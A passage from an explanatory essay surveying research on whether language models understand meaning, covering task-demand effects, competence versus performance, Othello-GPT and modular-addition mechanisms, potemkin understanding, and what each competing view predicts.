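In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested the first kind of obstacle on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They tested each of four abilities in two ways. In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The researchers either had the model write an answer or compared the probabilities it gave to the right and tempting answers. Comparing probabilities demands less of the model.

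They predicted that the harder format would hurt weaker models more, much as extra demands hurt younger children more. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the gap between the two formats as

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{easy}}}{1-p_{\text{easy}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{hard}}}{1-p_{\text{hard}}}$$

where each *p* is the model's accuracy in that format. With invented numbers, a small model that scores 60% in the easier format and 20% in the harder one has a gap of 1.8. A larger model that scores 90% and 75% has a gap of 1.1.

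The gap generally shrank as models got larger, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was problems like the one about the coat, where the trend could have been chance. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer on those problems, so an easier format doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. The gap also shrank during training in the one model tracked over time. All the models were from 2024 or earlier and had no instruction tuning, so the gap could be very different in current chat models.

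Obstacles can also distort comparisons with people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given no examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

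### When a failure should count

People can use the distinction to excuse any failure, because they can always find some obstacle to blame. Such an explanation is useful only if it predicts when the model will succeed. Anyone who offers one should be able to identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then answers correctly.

Firestone gives two cases where removing the obstacle didn't help. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. In another study, nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks only had to answer "same" or "different", and the researchers had ruled out poor resolution as the cause. In both cases, the failure is good evidence that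 the ability was missing.

Researchers have also removed possible obstacles for language models, with mixed results. GPT-5 did much better on garden-path sentences when it could reason for longer, which is strong evidence that it could do more than its quick answers showed. The model wrote the extra steps itself, so allowing them is more like giving a student paper than giving them the answers, though a critic might say that the extra reasoning created the ability instead of revealing it. Telling DeepSeek R1 that an altered puzzle was correct as written barely helped, which is evidence against the explanation that it had assumed a typing error. Blocking later attention heads in Llama 3.1 fixed some of its mistakes on negated prompts, which supports the interference explanation for those mistakes, but most remained.

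Some fixes supply missing knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, the person should expect chocolate, but if it's transparent, they can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 didn't adjust its answer when the bag was made transparent. Other researchers later found that models made far fewer such mistakes when the text spelled out what these details implied, for example that people can see into a transparent bag. This suggests the models could often work out what someone would believe, but didn't connect "transparent" with seeing the contents. In ordinary English, though, making that connection is part of understanding the word, so the failure still shows a gap in understanding.

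Success after training on more examples is weaker evidence that a model already had an ability, because training changes the model. BERT learned to judge negated statements after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that it could do so beforehand.

### Whether people match patterns too

Studdiford and Lupyan think both sides are wrong to assume that people normally understand everyday situations by applying general rules. They point out that people know how to tell odd numbers from even ones, yet often mistake 798 for odd. Many of those who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. So people have the same gap between stating a rule and applying it that Zhang treats as a basic flaw in language models.

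On this view, pattern matching is the normal way to reason for both people and models. A person compares the whole situation with what they know, so details that shouldn't matter can affect the answer. For example, people were about twice as likely to say that an empty teapot had made the table wet when it fell over as to say this of an empty jar. Pattern matching leads to a mistake here, but it's often useful because what happens in everyday life usually depends on details that no simple rule covers.

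Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people's errors aren't just performance slips, because people often repeated them on a second try. But repeated errors don't rule out performance problems, since an obstacle that is always present will cause the same mistake every time. Limited memory, for example, makes a deeply nested sentence hard on the second reading too.

They also accept that people can think about a problem in the abstract and see that they were wrong. This concession matters because sceptics can say that models lack this ability. Reasoning models are the best place to look for something similar, since they can check their own steps. DeepSeek R1 avoided many of the errors that people made, but Studdiford and Lupyan didn't establish whether it used more abstract rules or just better patterns.

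### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Other researchers think the question "Do models understand?" is too broad. In a 2023 survey of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed studying different modes of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. Keller and Eisenmann summarise the survey's account of understanding as knowledge of causes and concepts, where concepts are mental models of the world and oneself. A model might lack much of this knowledge and still have a different kind of understanding, based on patterns in far more text than any person could read.

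*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar position. It argues that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, meaning they can generalise and reason through several steps. But it argues that they lack human-like understanding, because they have no body and don't keep learning from experience as people do.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses evidence from inside models to distinguish three levels of understanding. It starts from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected.

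| Level | What the model connects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal pattern that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
| State of the world | Concepts, to form facts that can change | A model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board |
| Principled | Many facts, through a general rule | A small model found a general method for a type of addition |

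They also argue that a single model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from general rules to memorised phrases, working at the same time. For example, researchers have found a mechanism that follows the logic of arguments such as "All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. Therefore, all apples are fruits." When a similarly valid argument has strange premises, such as "All apples are vegetations", mechanisms that respond to the content can override this one, making the model less likely to accept the conclusion.

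This fits the research on negation well. A model can contain a mechanism that correctly combines "not" with "amphibian" and still answer "frog" because other parts of the model make that word more likely. There is no simple answer to whether such a model understands "not", because the model as a whole often mishandles the word even though one part of it handles it correctly.

This account is weak because almost any result fits it. Researchers can say that a general mechanism determined the model's answer whenever it succeeds and that a shortcut did whenever it fails. The account makes a prediction only when researchers identify the mechanisms first and then say which sentences the model will get wrong.

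It's also hard to say how closely a mechanism has to resemble a human one. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people usually feel uncomfortable when they learn that one of their beliefs is false. It's debatable whether this discomfort is necessary for having beliefs or just happens to accompany them in people. Millière and Rathkopf think a mechanism should be judged by how general it is. A method that works for any two numbers counts as competence at addition even if no person would use it, whereas a table of memorised sums doesn't.

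### Whether meaning and statistics exclude each other

Learning statistics and understanding meaning are compatible, though people often contrast them. "Statistical" describes how a model learns, and a representation of meaning is something it might learn that way. The board-game and addition models show how this can happen.

The addition model learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. Its training data contained some of the possible sums with their answers, but not the rule. At first it memorised the examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all the new ones right.

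Researchers found that the model had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. To add two numbers, it combined their rotations. In simplified form, the score for each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where each *k* is a different speed of rotation. For 55 + 71, the right answer of 13 gives a cosine of exactly 1 at every speed. The wrong answer 14 gives 0.998 when *k* is 1, which is almost as high, but −0.94 when *k* is 50. The model used five speeds, so that only the right answer scored highly on all of them. This is a general method, although the model learned it entirely from examples.

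Othello-GPT is more relevant to the debate about language because it learned about a game without being shown the board or the rules. Researchers trained it to predict the next move from written lists of moves. It predicted legal moves even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training data.

To find out how, they trained simple classifiers that could read the state of each of the 64 squares almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using this representation of the board to choose its moves. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this representation and more on simpler rules of thumb. A model can therefore learn a good representation of a situation and still not always use it.

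These results show that prediction can produce more than surface associations, but they don't show that chat models represent the meaning of "not" in the same way. Othello is a small game in which the moves completely determine the board. A story about a bakery leaves much unstated, and a model can often predict its next word without working out whether the shop is open.

Saying that a model is "just predicting the next token" doesn't settle the question either. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to describing a person's behaviour in terms of neurons, which doesn't normally rule out explaining it in terms of beliefs. Anyone who thinks the two kinds of explanation conflict for models needs to say why they don't conflict for people. Keller and Eisenmann add that a simple goal can produce complicated abilities. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals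 that defend territory and form social bonds.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the contrast between meaning and statistical features for a different reason. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in holding that language is the totality of texts, organised by how often things occur in them. If so, a model that has learned these frequencies has learned the language. But this view leaves out the part of meaning that the tests are about. Even if "The bakery is open" is more common than "The bakery is not open", that doesn't determine which sentence is true of a particular bakery.

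### What success would show

Success on a test, like failure, can have several explanations. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Without understanding anything, it would pass any test that the table covered. No language model works entirely like this, but models memorise parts of their training text, so a right answer to a question that appears in that text is weak evidence of understanding.

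Passing a test is weak evidence that a model understands negation if a model without that understanding would probably pass too. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a model is equally likely to understand negation or not, and that a model that understands it would pass 95% of the time. If a model that doesn't understand it would pass 50% of the time, a pass raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 66%. If the test is so similar to the training data that a model without understanding would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

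New questions help, but it's hard to say how new they have to be. Changing the names in a well-known puzzle may not be enough. But people also rely on problems they have seen before, so it would be unfair to require a model to succeed without any relevant experience.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a further problem with testing models on human exams. A few questions can test a person's understanding because people tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways. If someone can explain what "not" does and give a correct example, we can usually assume they will understand ordinary negated sentences. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it could pass the same exam and then fail on those sentences. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding" and reports that it was common even in models that did well on standard tests.

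These failures are a good reason not to rely on definitions and exam scores alone. It is more useful to test the same ability in many ways, including on pairs of sentences where a shortcut would give the wrong answer. But it would be too strict to say that a model understands a concept only if it never makes an unusual mistake.

### What each view predicts

The four views overlap, but they lead to different expectations about stronger models and about tests that nobody has trained on.

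| View | Stronger models | Tests nobody has trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Models match text without understanding it | They improve mainly on familiar kinds of question | Scores fall sharply, even when the questions are no harder |
| Failures reflect performance, not competence | Awkward formats and short answers matter less | Scores hold up once the obstacles are gone |
| People and models both match patterns | They may make fewer mistakes than people but remain sensitive to content | Familiar situations are easier than unfamiliar ones with the same logic |
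| Understanding comes in kinds and degrees | They improve unevenly | Results depend on whether the model has learned a general mechanism for the task |

Progress so far counts against the strongest form of the first view. Zhang argued in July 2025 that the design of language models doesn't support principled reasoning that builds up from parts. Keller and Eisenmann note that models performed at gold-medal level that same year in the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require this kind of reasoning. A sceptic could still hold that models reason well about mathematics, where developers can easily check and reward right answers, but follow ordinary sentences less reliably.

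Better scores on old tests can't show whether models understand meaning. An early version of the study by Dentella and colleagues appeared in 2023, so o1 may have trained on discussions of such puzzles before it got them all right. The best models' high scores on the newer questions in Humanity's First Exam are more informative, because they are hard to explain if models can only repeat familiar answers. But these models' remaining mistakes clustered in a way that suggests particular, stable weaknesses.

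Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model has if it learned a general rule during training, from "fluid" understanding, which it has if it can work out a new rule when it meets an unfamiliar problem. In 2025 they thought models had much more crystallized than fluid understanding, though models have improved a great deal since then. Ordinary negation should need only crystallized understanding, because "not" is in every model's training text. To test fluid understanding, a prompt could define, once, a made-up word that reverses the meaning of a sentence. If a model handled "not" well but failed with the new word, even with a simple format and plenty of time to reason, the failure would be hard to attribute to performance limits.
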